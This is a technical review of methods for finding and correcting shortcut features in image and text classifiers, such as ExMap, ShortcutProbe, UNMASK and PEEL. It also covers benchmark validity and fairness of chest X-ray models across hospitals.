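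ExMap assumes that the maps divide mainly by whether the image has the shortcut feature. Waterbirds suits this assumption well because half of each class in the validation set has the unusual background. The division would probably be harder to find if the validation set had the same proportions as the training set, because the 5% of exceptions might not form their own cluster.

The paper also reports accuracy on test birds without a background: 44.2% after standard training, 64.7% after last-layer retraining with true labels, and 78.5% with ExMap's groups. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that standard networks scored over 90%, even on the worst group, with the birds on plain grey. Because the two results for standard training differ so much, the comparison between methods is more informative than the 44.2% figure.

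### Looking for what mistakes have in common

ShortcutProbe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, looks for directions in a network's representation instead of groups of images. Suppose the network classifies both a duck on a lake and a sparrow on a lake as "waterbird". The two birds belong to different classes, so whatever led to the same prediction is probably a shortcut feature.

The method collects such cases from a held-out *probe set* and learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix $A$. It projects each image's representation $v$ onto them:

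$$s = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v$$

Training adjusts $A$ until the classifier gives the same answer from the projection $s$ as from the whole image, while keeping $s$ close to $v$. The method then refits the last layer by minimising

$$\lambda\,\frac{L_{\text{ori}}}{L_{\text{spu}}},$$

where $L_{\text{ori}}$ is the loss on the full representations and $L_{\text{spu}}$ is the loss on the projections. The ratio is small when the classifier does well on the images but badly on what it gets from the suspected directions alone.

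The method relies on images that the network misclassifies in the same way sharing a shortcut feature, but they may share a core feature instead. If the network mistakes a landbird for a waterbird because its bill looks like a duck's, the method may suppress the bill feature. The probe set must also contain enough exceptions to the shortcut for the network to make mistakes on them. As in last-layer retraining, the network must not have trained on the probe set.

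### Testing suspected cues by editing

Ravuru and Srivastava used a method called UNMASK to test BERT and RoBERTa for shortcuts by editing suspected patterns out of texts. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, writing each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Because each pattern is code, UNMASK can check it on the whole dataset. It keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

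The code also checks that each edit has removed its pattern, and a second language model checks that the edit has preserved the meaning relevant to the label. A pattern counts as a shortcut only if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label significantly, and by more than three percentage points on average.

One of the ten patterns for MultiNLI was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. It raised the odds of its label tenfold, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it by this test. The word "never" raises the odds of contradiction less than threefold.

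In film reviews, the researchers found many words that predicted the verdict, but editing them out did not significantly affect the classifier for any of the 13 patterns they could test. They regard this as the right result, since a sentiment classifier should use words of praise. An edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive has to leave or add other praise, so the classifier's answer stays the same. Which features can turn out to be shortcuts therefore depends on what the second language model judges to be the same meaning, and this judgement provides the knowledge of the task that the training data lack.

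The confirmed patterns can serve as group labels. On CivilComments, six of the ten patterns contained identity terms and covered six of the dataset's eight demographic groups, all but "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer with these patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported with hand-made labels. Groups based on single words that correlate with the label gave 64.8%.

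The best way to use the patterns depended on the task. On MultiNLI, last-layer retraining was no better than standard training, but combining BERT with a second model trained only on the patterns raised accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, on a test where words shared by the two sentences are misleading. On CivilComments, the basic version of that combined method did better with the single words than with UNMASK's patterns.

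UNMASK can only find shortcuts that a short program can detect, which excludes topic and writing style. When several patterns occur in one text, UNMASK usually removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

### Several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a background scene and another object on the right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the city cars are in a city scene such as an alley, and 95% are next to a city object such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country scenes such as forest roads, and with country objects such as cows, at the same rates.

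The two correlations are independent given the label, so only 0.25% of the training pictures have both a misleading background and a misleading object. According to *GRIT* (2025), that is 10 pictures per class, compared with 3,610 in which both match the label.

Li and colleagues found that many remedies reduced reliance on one of these features but worsened performance on images where the other was misleading. *ExMap* reports the same effect for last-layer retraining with group labels. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls below the average for the training proportions, depending on which features are misleading.

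| Method | Background only | Object only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 8.2 | 14.2 | 69.0 |
| Retrained against the background | 0.3 | 29.2 | 33.2 |
| Retrained against the object | 16.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| Retrained against both | 4.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| ExMap, without group labels | 5.9 | 9.9 | 30.7 |

Correcting for the background almost removed the background gap but doubled the object gap, and correcting for the object had the same side effect on the background gap. ExMap reduced all three gaps, though less than retraining with labels for both shortcuts did.

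Li and colleagues also discovered a watermark shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have Chinese writing across the middle, usually the name of a factory or a contact person. When they added similar writing to all the validation pictures, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 points. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, which weaken the texture cue, lost less accuracy overall (17.3 points). But the writing raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the standard network, so by that measure it relied more on the watermark.

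Networks also rely on some shortcuts more than others. In experiments with ImageNet pictures, *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that networks relied strongly on backgrounds and weakly on watermarks. A network trained with both shortcuts did better on altered pictures than one trained with the background shortcut alone. Zhao and colleagues infer that someone who doesn't know which shortcut is weak could remove it and increase the network's reliance on a stronger one.

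### An additive rule

Alavi offers an explanation for the side effect that doesn't require the second shortcut to get stronger. In a simplified linear model, each feature has a fixed strength. The classifier's score for the right answer is the strength of the core feature, plus the strengths of the shortcut features that agree with the label, minus the strengths of those that mislead:

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{mislead}} s_j$$

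The answer is right if $M$ is above zero. Label-preserving edits that randomise a shortcut feature in every training image *neutralise* it, meaning that they set its strength to zero.

The strengths depend on how the classifier learns. With unlimited, noisy data, a feature that agrees with the label a fraction $\rho$ of the time has strength $\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, which is 2.9 for 95% and 2.2 for 90%. For a max-margin classifier on noiseless data, the strength is proportional to the square of the feature's size. In the earlier example with inputs $(y, 3y)$, the core feature has strength 1 and the shortcut has strength 9, so the flipped input scores 1 − 9 = −8, as before.

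Suppose the strengths are 1 for the bird, 2 for the background and 1.5 for a watermark. The table gives the score in each group before and after edits.

| What misleads | No edits | Background neutralised | Watermark neutralised | Both neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Watermark | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Background | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | −2.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |

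Suppose an image's watermark points to the wrong class but its background points to the right one. The image scores 1 (bird) + 2 (background) − 1.5 (watermark) = 1.5, so the classifier gets it right. Once edits neutralise the background, the score falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the classifier gets it wrong, even though its relative weights on the bird and the watermark haven't changed. So if the gap for one shortcut widens after another is removed, that doesn't by itself show that the network relies more on the remaining shortcut.

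The lowest score over all groups rises from −2.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that neutralising another shortcut always raises this lowest score, so worst-group accuracy can't fall. Accuracy may not rise either, since the model still misclassifies a group with a score of −0.5. The model classifies every group correctly only when the core feature is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts together. If the bird feature had a strength of 1.6, neutralising the background would have been enough.

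The UrbanCars results fit this rule fairly well. After the background is neutralised, it shouldn't matter whether the background misleads, so the gap for the object alone should equal the gap for both. In that row of the table, these gaps were 29.2 and 33.2 points. In the row where the object is neutralised, the gaps for the background alone and for both were 16.3 and 19.1 points.

The rule also exposes a weakness in tests that count changed predictions, as the spurious score does. For example, a core feature of strength 1 and two shortcuts of strength 0.8, all in agreement, give the classifier a score of 2.6. Reversing either shortcut lowers the classifier's score to 1, so the prediction stays the same and the test misses both shortcuts. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6, which changes the prediction. Measuring the change in the classifier's score would reveal both shortcuts, because each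 reversal changes it by 1.6.

### Photographs with two shortcuts

Alavi turned these results into a procedure called PEEL (Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn):

1. Propose kinds of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Edit held-out images and keep the edits that an automatic validator accepts as label-preserving.
3. Measure how much each kind of edit changes the network's score, compared with harmless edits such as a horizontal flip. Audit a sample of the effective edits and discard any kind that too often changes the label.
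4. Retrain on the edited images, with a penalty if the network's output differs between an image and its edited copy, and repeat until no kind of edit moves the score more than the harmless ones do.

To test the rule on photographs, Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a faint watermark that matches the label in 90% of training images. The background matches the label in 95%. After standard training, a ResNet-50 was 98.9% accurate on images like the training set and 66.5% accurate on the worst group.

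Neutralising only the background raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Neutralising only the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but accuracy on images where only the background was misleading fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Neutralising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The drops were small compared with the gains for the worst group.

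PEEL identified both shortcuts and also reached 98.2%. Last-layer retraining, the best method that used group labels, reached 89.6%. PEEL had an advantage here because Alavi had assembled the images from separate birds, backgrounds and watermarks and could edit each one exactly.

### Edits that wrongly pass as label-preserving

A validator sometimes accepts an edit that has changed the core feature, for example by turning a duck into a sparrow while the label remains "waterbird". Alavi calls this a *false accept*. Its harm depends on the shortcuts still in the data.

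Suppose the bird always determines the label, the background is neutralised, and the watermark agrees with the label in 90% of images. If more than 10% of the edits are false accepts, the bird matches the label in under 90% of the edited images, so the watermark is the better predictor. In the linear model with equal-sized classes, the worst group fails at exactly this 10% threshold. If the watermark is neutralised too, the limit on false accepts rises to 50%.

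Max-margin classifiers can be far more sensitive. Let the first number in each input be the bird and the second the watermark, and let a genuine image with label 1 be (1, 1). A false accept with label 1 is (−1, 1). The two conditions on the weights are

$$w_1 + w_2 \ge 1, \qquad -w_1 + w_2 \ge 1.$$

Adding them gives $w_2 \ge 1$, so the shortest solution is (0, 1), which ignores the bird. In a simulation, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. This extreme result occurs only when the remaining shortcut never points to the wrong label in the data.

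In the photographs, Alavi created false accepts by pasting in a bird of the other class and keeping the label. With only the background neutralised, a false-accept rate of 5% lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. With both shortcuts neutralised, the network tolerated a higher rate. The limits predicted in advance, 10% and 50%, were too high because only 21% of the images were waterbirds, and the smaller class can tolerate fewer errors. Correcting for this imbalance gives limits of 3% and 21%, which match the results, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the first prediction fail.

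PEEL's audit detected the bird swaps because all 50 sampled swaps had changed the label. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. The penalty for inconsistent outputs made false accepts more harmful. At a false-accept rate of 10%, with both shortcuts neutralised, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

### Exact edits and generated edits

PEEL needs a list of possible edits. A second version, MD-PEEL, builds one from the network's mistakes. An image-captioning model describes held-out images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and training images that it classifies correctly with high confidence. A language model turns the differences between the two sets of captions into hypotheses, such as "forest background", and discards any that concern the object itself. Like UNMASK, MD-PEEL relies on the language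 model to determine what belongs to the task.

For each hypothesis, MD-PEEL either picks an exact edit from a library or uses an image generator to make one. Exact edits exist only for the first two datasets in the table, which gives worst-group accuracy. Spawrious is a benchmark that links classes to locations, and its figures are for the one-to-one version.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious |
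|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% |
| MD-PEEL, exact edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | – | – |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Last-layer retraining, with group labels | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% |

With exact edits and no group labels, MD-PEEL beat last-layer retraining by 1.3 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on UrbanCars. But the library contained only three edits, which swap the background, the watermark or the second object. Someone who knew the benchmarks had already named the shortcuts, and the language model only had to choose among them.

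Generated edits are a more realistic test, since in practice nobody has prepared a library of edits, but using them lowered the score on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. They damaged the object at most 0.3% of the time, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type. On CelebA, MD-PEEL identified gender as the shortcut but didn't correct it. In one run, the audit rejected the edit that changed gender and kept one that changed beards. In the other two runs, no edit passed the audit.

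ShortcutProbe, which generates no images, did better than generated edits on three of the four datasets. It gained nothing on Spawrious, perhaps because the held-out images there came from the training distribution, while those for Waterbirds and UrbanCars were balanced. But that can't be the whole explanation, because CelebA's held-out images weren't balanced either, and ShortcutProbe still helped there.

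Finding the shortcuts automatically may also be unnecessary when edits are easy to make. On MultiNLI, Alavi trained a classifier on all 12 available types of rewriting. The classifier reached 64.7% on the test where shared words mislead, compared with 62.8% when using only the types MD-PEEL selected and 59.0% with standard training.

### Limits of the linear theory

Alavi's theorems assume that each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, that the features are independent given the label, and that every training image has been edited. In simulations that broke the last assumption by editing half of the inputs, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the neutralised shortcuts kept some of their weight.

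Deep networks partly followed the rule. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Alavi tried all 16 combinations of neutralised shortcuts. Of the significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. But groups whose accuracy should have stayed the same under the theory lost 8.5 points on average. The theory describes images in which the core feature gives the right answer, whereas real cats can be hard to recognise, and a shortcut that agrees with the label helps the network classify them. False accepts also lowered accuracy gradually, rather than at the sharp limit that the linear model predicts.

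Last-layer retraining worked poorly in the same experiment. With all four shortcuts neutralised, training the whole network gave a worst-group accuracy of about 71%, but refitting only the last layer gave 19.0%. This network had no pretraining, and the shortcuts were so much stronger a signal than the animal that its earlier layers had apparently learned little about cats and dogs. Refitting the last layer reached 95.7% on the photographs with two shortcuts, where the network was pretrained on ImageNet.

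PEEL also calculates an upper limit on a network's error after edits, but the limit covers only the kinds of edit PEEL has tried. To test what happens outside that range, Alavi added four more shortcuts to the cat and dog pictures and neutralised only the original four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the new shortcuts were misleading. A test that counted changed predictions found none of the eight shortcuts in three of five runs. PEEL's test, however, measures changes in the score, and it found all eight when the list of edits included them.

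## Whether gains on benchmarks carry over to other data

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from a few datasets, especially Waterbirds and CelebA. If a method scores well on them because it can correct shortcuts in general, it should also do well on other datasets with shortcuts, and perhaps on images from a hospital not represented in the training data.

### Gains depend on the type of shift

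Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. They treat a spurious correlation as one of four ways training data can differ from test data. The other three are attribute values that are rare in training (*attribute imbalance*), classes that are rare in training (*class imbalance*), and attribute values that are missing from training (*attribute generalisation*). A bird classifier faces the last problem if it trains on birds over water and forest and then has to recognise birds in a desert.

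The last layer and the earlier layers were trained separately, each either in the standard way or on balanced data, to find out which part of a network needs correcting. The data was balanced by class because no group labels were used. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with standard training.

| Type of shift | Balancing the earlier layers | Balancing the last layer |
|---|---|---|
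| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the last layer helped with two of the four problems. Some of the gain on spurious correlations may come from correcting class imbalance, since Waterbirds and CelebA have both problems. Nothing helped with attribute values that were missing from training.

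On some datasets, including chest X-rays, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a classifier's predictions for a class that are right. A network can find more of the sick patients in a rare group by diagnosing more people as sick overall, but it then wrongly diagnoses more healthy people.

Yang and colleagues also suggest selecting models without group labels by picking the one with the highest accuracy on its worst class. On six datasets, models selected this way had worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below the best possible choice on average, compared with 15.0 points below for models selected by overall accuracy. But the criterion can miss a shortcut that works equally well in every class. On data like the Waterbirds training set, the background-only rule is right for 95% of the landbirds and 95% of the waterbirds, so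 its worst-class accuracy is high.

### When benchmarks disagree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reanalysed these results to see whether different datasets favour the same methods. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a set of everyday images in 60 classes. DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

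That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yang and colleagues list NICO++ under the three other types of shift, not under spurious correlation. In their runs without group labels, DFR came first on both datasets, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++. Bell and colleagues used other results from the same paper. The NICO++ scores also varied by up to four points between runs, so the ranking is noisy. The weak agreement between Waterbirds and CelebA is harder to dismiss, because both contain a strong spurious correlation.

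Bell and colleagues propose three tests for a benchmark:

1. *ERM failure*: standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
2. *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
3. *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

The third test requires a measure of how similar two problems are. The strength of the correlation isn't enough, because a network that sees only grey images can't use colour however well it predicts the label. What matters is also how easily the network can learn the shortcut feature and how hard the intended task is. To capture all three, Bell and colleagues define

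$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

Here $X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst group in the test set. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network after standard training, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with examples weighted in inverse proportion to the size of their group. For a single image, $K$ would be 1.32 if the standard network gave the correct label a probability of 0.16 and the reweighted one gave it 0.60. A high $K$ means the spurious correlation makes the task much harder.

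The measure changed as intended when the researchers altered Waterbirds. It rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. They also built a copy with urban and rural backgrounds, which had the same $K$ as the original.

The table shows some of the results. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. One is between groups under standard training, and the other is between methods on the worst group. The last column measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with others falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so higher is better.

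| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
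| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three tests and that MultiNLI fails the third. The ImageNetBG result is convincing, since standard training did about equally well on every group. The MultiNLI result is doubtful because CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the set, so MultiNLI's score must rest mostly on comparisons with image benchmarks, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that $K$ isn't comparable between image networks and language models.

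Four simple methods held up best across benchmarks: sampling groups equally, weighting groups by inverse size, Group DRO, and CRT, which retrains the last layer on balanced samples. Their worst-group accuracy had a high median and varied little between datasets. This fits the earlier reruns by Idrissi and colleagues, in which simple balancing was competitive with more elaborate methods.

Bell and colleagues recommend that someone with a new dataset compute its $K$, find the benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best on it. They report that this gave the best result on five of eight test datasets, including one tie. On MetaShift, it gave the worst result, 72.3% compared with 80.0% for the method with the best average over valid benchmarks. Averaged over the eight datasets, worst-group accuracy was 71.8% when the method was chosen by the closest benchmark, 72.3% when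 it was chosen by the average over valid benchmarks, and 71.5% when it was chosen by the average over all benchmarks. These differences are too small to establish that similarity in $K$ is a good guide. Computing $K$ also requires group labels, and anyone who has those could try several methods on the new dataset directly.

One of the eight, Dollar Street, contains photographs of household objects from different parts of the world. Image networks are known to do worse on photographs from outside the West, but $K$ was low, so remedies for shortcuts may be unsuited to that problem. The best of the three choices reached only 59.3% on the worst region.

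### A comparison with eight exceptions

In most of these benchmarks, even the rare groups have dozens or hundreds of training images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, April 2026) compares five corrections when these groups are much smaller.

Eight of the nine settings come from four datasets, each made into a symmetric and an asymmetric version. In the symmetric version, the shortcut feature points to the right label in 98% of the images of each class. In the asymmetric version, 98% of the images in one class lack the feature, and half of those in the other class have it. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, so every minority group has eight training images and two validation images. The ninth setting is the original version of the ovarian follicle dataset described earlier,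 whose smallest group has 93 training images. The table gives average-group accuracy. Methods that need group labels were given the true ones.

| Setting | No correction | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiles, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
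| Smiles, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Tumours, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Tumours, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

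CFKD, which trains on altered images that a teacher has judged, came first in six of the nine settings. It was the only method that made a substantial difference for classifying blond hair, where the shortcut feature is gender. When ranked by worst-group accuracy, it came first in only four settings.

On the asymmetric tumour images, CFKD left average-group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why CFKD failed. The altered images looked plausible to them, but it takes a specialist to judge whether an altered cell still shows cancer.

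The comparison is not independent evidence for CFKD, because Bender was the first author of the paper that introduced the method and both researchers co-wrote its 2025 follow-up. CFKD's scores on the symmetric squares, smiles and tumours are also identical to those in the 2025 paper, so they probably come from the same runs.

The set-up also favoured CFKD. Its teacher was again an oracle, trained on a balanced version of the same data. DFR got no extra data, on the grounds that this would be unfair to the other methods, so it had to reuse 32 training images. The network already classified most of these perfectly, which left almost no error to correct. On the follicles, where it had 372 images, DFR came within about one point of CFKD. The results show how badly DFR works without held-out exceptions, but they are weaker evidence of which method is better when an expert could either judge altered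 images or label more real ones.

### Group labels from clustered maps

Every method in the comparison except CFKD needs labels that mark which images contain the shortcut feature. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps, and found them usable in only five of the nine settings.

SpRAy's labels were almost perfect on the squares, where the shortcut feature is the brightness of the background. On the symmetric smiles, it put 30 unsmiling portraits in the group with a bold copyright tag, but only six of them belonged there. It never separated the portraits by gender. The maps grouped by background colour instead, and some of the tumour images grouped by a black bar across the picture. Both features probably correlated with the class labels by chance in such small samples, so SpRAy may have found real shortcuts that nobody had planned.

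Automatic clustering almost never worked. The researchers had to plot the maps in two dimensions, try many settings and draw the clusters by hand. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same labels.

With SpRAy's labels, DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC still improved average-group accuracy in all five settings. RR-ClArC was less reliable. On the follicles, it scored 79.8% with true labels and 68.8% with SpRAy's, which is worse than no correction. On the symmetric squares, its score rose from 79.6% with true labels to 86.8% with SpRAy's, but label errors can't explain that difference because the two sets of labels were nearly identical.

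### Choosing a model with two images

The choice of settings is a more likely explanation. Delzer and Bender selected each corrected model by average-group accuracy on the validation set, where a minority group has two images. Classifying one more of them correctly raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5 points. RR-ClArC has many settings to tune, including a penalty weight that they varied from 0.1 to 10 million. The more combinations they tried, the more likely one was to classify both images correctly by luck.

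P-ClArC had the same problem. On the asymmetric blond-hair data, its projection worked best at the sixth of twelve layers, but validation accuracy was highest at the first. On the follicles, where the minority groups had more than two validation images, the selected version scored 76.6%, while an otherwise identical version with a different estimate of the concept direction would have reached 81.1%. The top 20 models from RR-ClArC's search on the smiles with SpRAy's labels also included a good one, but the researchers could not identify it without the test set.

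Group DRO and DFR were less affected because they have few hyperparameters to choose. CFKD selects the model using the teacher's judgements instead of the validation groups. The study used one starting network for each setting, so small differences in its results table could be due to chance. The networks were also not pretrained, and better features might have made eight exceptions more useful.

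### Three claims about a corrected classifier

A paper that reports a successful correction may be claiming that the classifier relies less on the known shortcut, that it is more accurate on rare groups, or that it is more accurate at a new site, such as another hospital.

Class balancing can improve accuracy on rare groups without reducing a network's reliance on the shortcut. A network can also stop using the background and still misclassify the rare birds because it never learned what they look like.

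The second claim implies the third only under a strong condition. Suppose a new site has the same groups as the test set but in different proportions $q_g$, and the images within each group look the same. The accuracy there can't fall below the worst-group accuracy:

$$\sum_g q_g a_g \;\ge\; \min_g a_g$$

A classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 85% would get at least 85% right at a new site even if every waterbird there stood on land. But this lower bound doesn't apply to groups that weren't in the data, such as images from a hospital with a different scanner. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, balancing didn't help with this problem, which is called attribute generalisation.

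### Medical images with a reversed correlation

Patient sex affects the appearance of a chest X-ray, and a classifier can use it as a shortcut if one sex is sick more often in the training data. Müller and Berens tested remedies on CheXpert for detecting pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. They selected training images so that sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases. Most of their methods split a network's internal representation into one part for the diagnosis and one for sex, and penalise statistical dependence between the two.

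They tested each network on the original test set, a balanced one, and one where the correlation was reversed. The table gives the AUC for each. The last column shows how often a simple classifier correctly predicted a patient's sex from the features used for the diagnosis (chance is 50%).

| Method | Original | Balanced | Reversed | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
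| Repeating rare images | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance-correlation penalty and repetition | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Under standard training, the network did worse than chance when the correlation was reversed. Repeating the rare images recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Adding the distance-correlation penalty removed most of the remaining information about sex but hardly changed the AUC, so that information apparently did little harm. The penalty helped more on eye scans with an artificial filter as the shortcut feature, where the AUC under reversal was 0.74 with standard training, 0.90 with repetition, and 0.98 with repetition and the penalty.

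These results support the first two claims, but they depend on an unusually strong correlation. In the same study's test with handwritten digits, the remedies did not substantially improve on standard training until the correlation exceeded 85%. All the medical test images also came from the same datasets as the training images, so the results don't show what would happen at another hospital.

A network's reliance on a patient's sex is hard to check by eye because clinicians can't see most of the cues that the network uses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) ranks the regions of an image by their attribution in a diagnostic network and compares this ranking with that of a network trained to predict sex. If the two rankings are more alike than they would be for a diagnostic network trained on balanced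 data, this suggests a shortcut. The paper applies the method to chest X-rays and to brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, and reports that weakening the suspected regions in test images reduced the disparities for the worst group. Because the method only measures a correlation between rankings, it gives weaker evidence of reliance than an edit that changes only the cue.

### Fairness at other hospitals

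The largest test on data from other hospitals concerns fairness. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or the absence of any disease. They tested the models on five other datasets, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and measured how much the rate of missed disease differed by patients' age, sex or race.

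At home, the corrections worked. When detecting an enlarged heart, models with standard training differed by about 20 points in their rate of missed cases between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO and DANN could close the gap without much loss of overall accuracy. (DANN is an adversarial method, which trains the network so that a second network can't tell a patient's group from its features.)

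Models that were fairer on the Boston data were not consistently fairer on the external data. The researchers measured the correlation between fairness on the two for each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute. It was as high as 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but it was weakly positive in three combinations and negative in five, including −0.50 for a collapsed lung with patients grouped by both sex and race.

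A model trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays wrongly cleared sick men and sick women there at almost the same rate. On data from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. A correction that only equalises the groups' error rates at the training hospital can't prevent such a gap.

DANN had the smallest average fairness gaps on the external data. Choosing the model whose features revealed the least about a patient's group also worked better than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston. Adversarial training looks better here than in the comparison by Müller and Berens, where repeating rare images clearly beat it, but the two studies measured different outcomes. A fairness gap can shrink because a model gets worse for the group it did best on, so a smaller gap doesn't show that DANN made diagnoses more accurate at the new hospitals. In some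 cases, the fairer models also did worse on other measures, including how well their predicted probabilities matched the true rates.

Demographic features are not always shortcuts. Sex affects breast cancer risk, for example, so a model for that disease should use it. Removing information about sex would remove a core feature.

### Accuracy at a new site

Radiology models often perform worse at new sites. According to the review *Clinical AI in Radiology*, an analysis of 83 published studies found that almost half of the externally tested models lost at least a moderate amount of accuracy, and nearly a quarter lost a lot. Shortcuts are only one possible reason, since patients, equipment and disease definitions also differ between hospitals.

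The targeted edits by Gao and colleagues improved results at a new hospital and with new wildlife cameras and microphones, which is the best evidence that a shortcut remedy can help. For medical images more generally, *Drop the shortcuts* reports that augmentation improves fairness and makes race and other demographics harder for AI to detect. This finding is more relevant to the first claim than to the third.

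The table sets out the main evidence for each family of methods, including results from earlier sections.

| Method | Less reliance on the known shortcut | Better accuracy on rare groups | Better accuracy at a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to the training data | Exact edits on Waterbirds and UrbanCars | The same datasets | Tissue slides, wildlife cameras, birdsong |
| Balancing groups, Group DRO | Reversed correlation on chest X-rays, for balancing | CelebA, and MultiNLI for Group DRO | Smaller fairness gaps in some cases, accuracy gain not shown |
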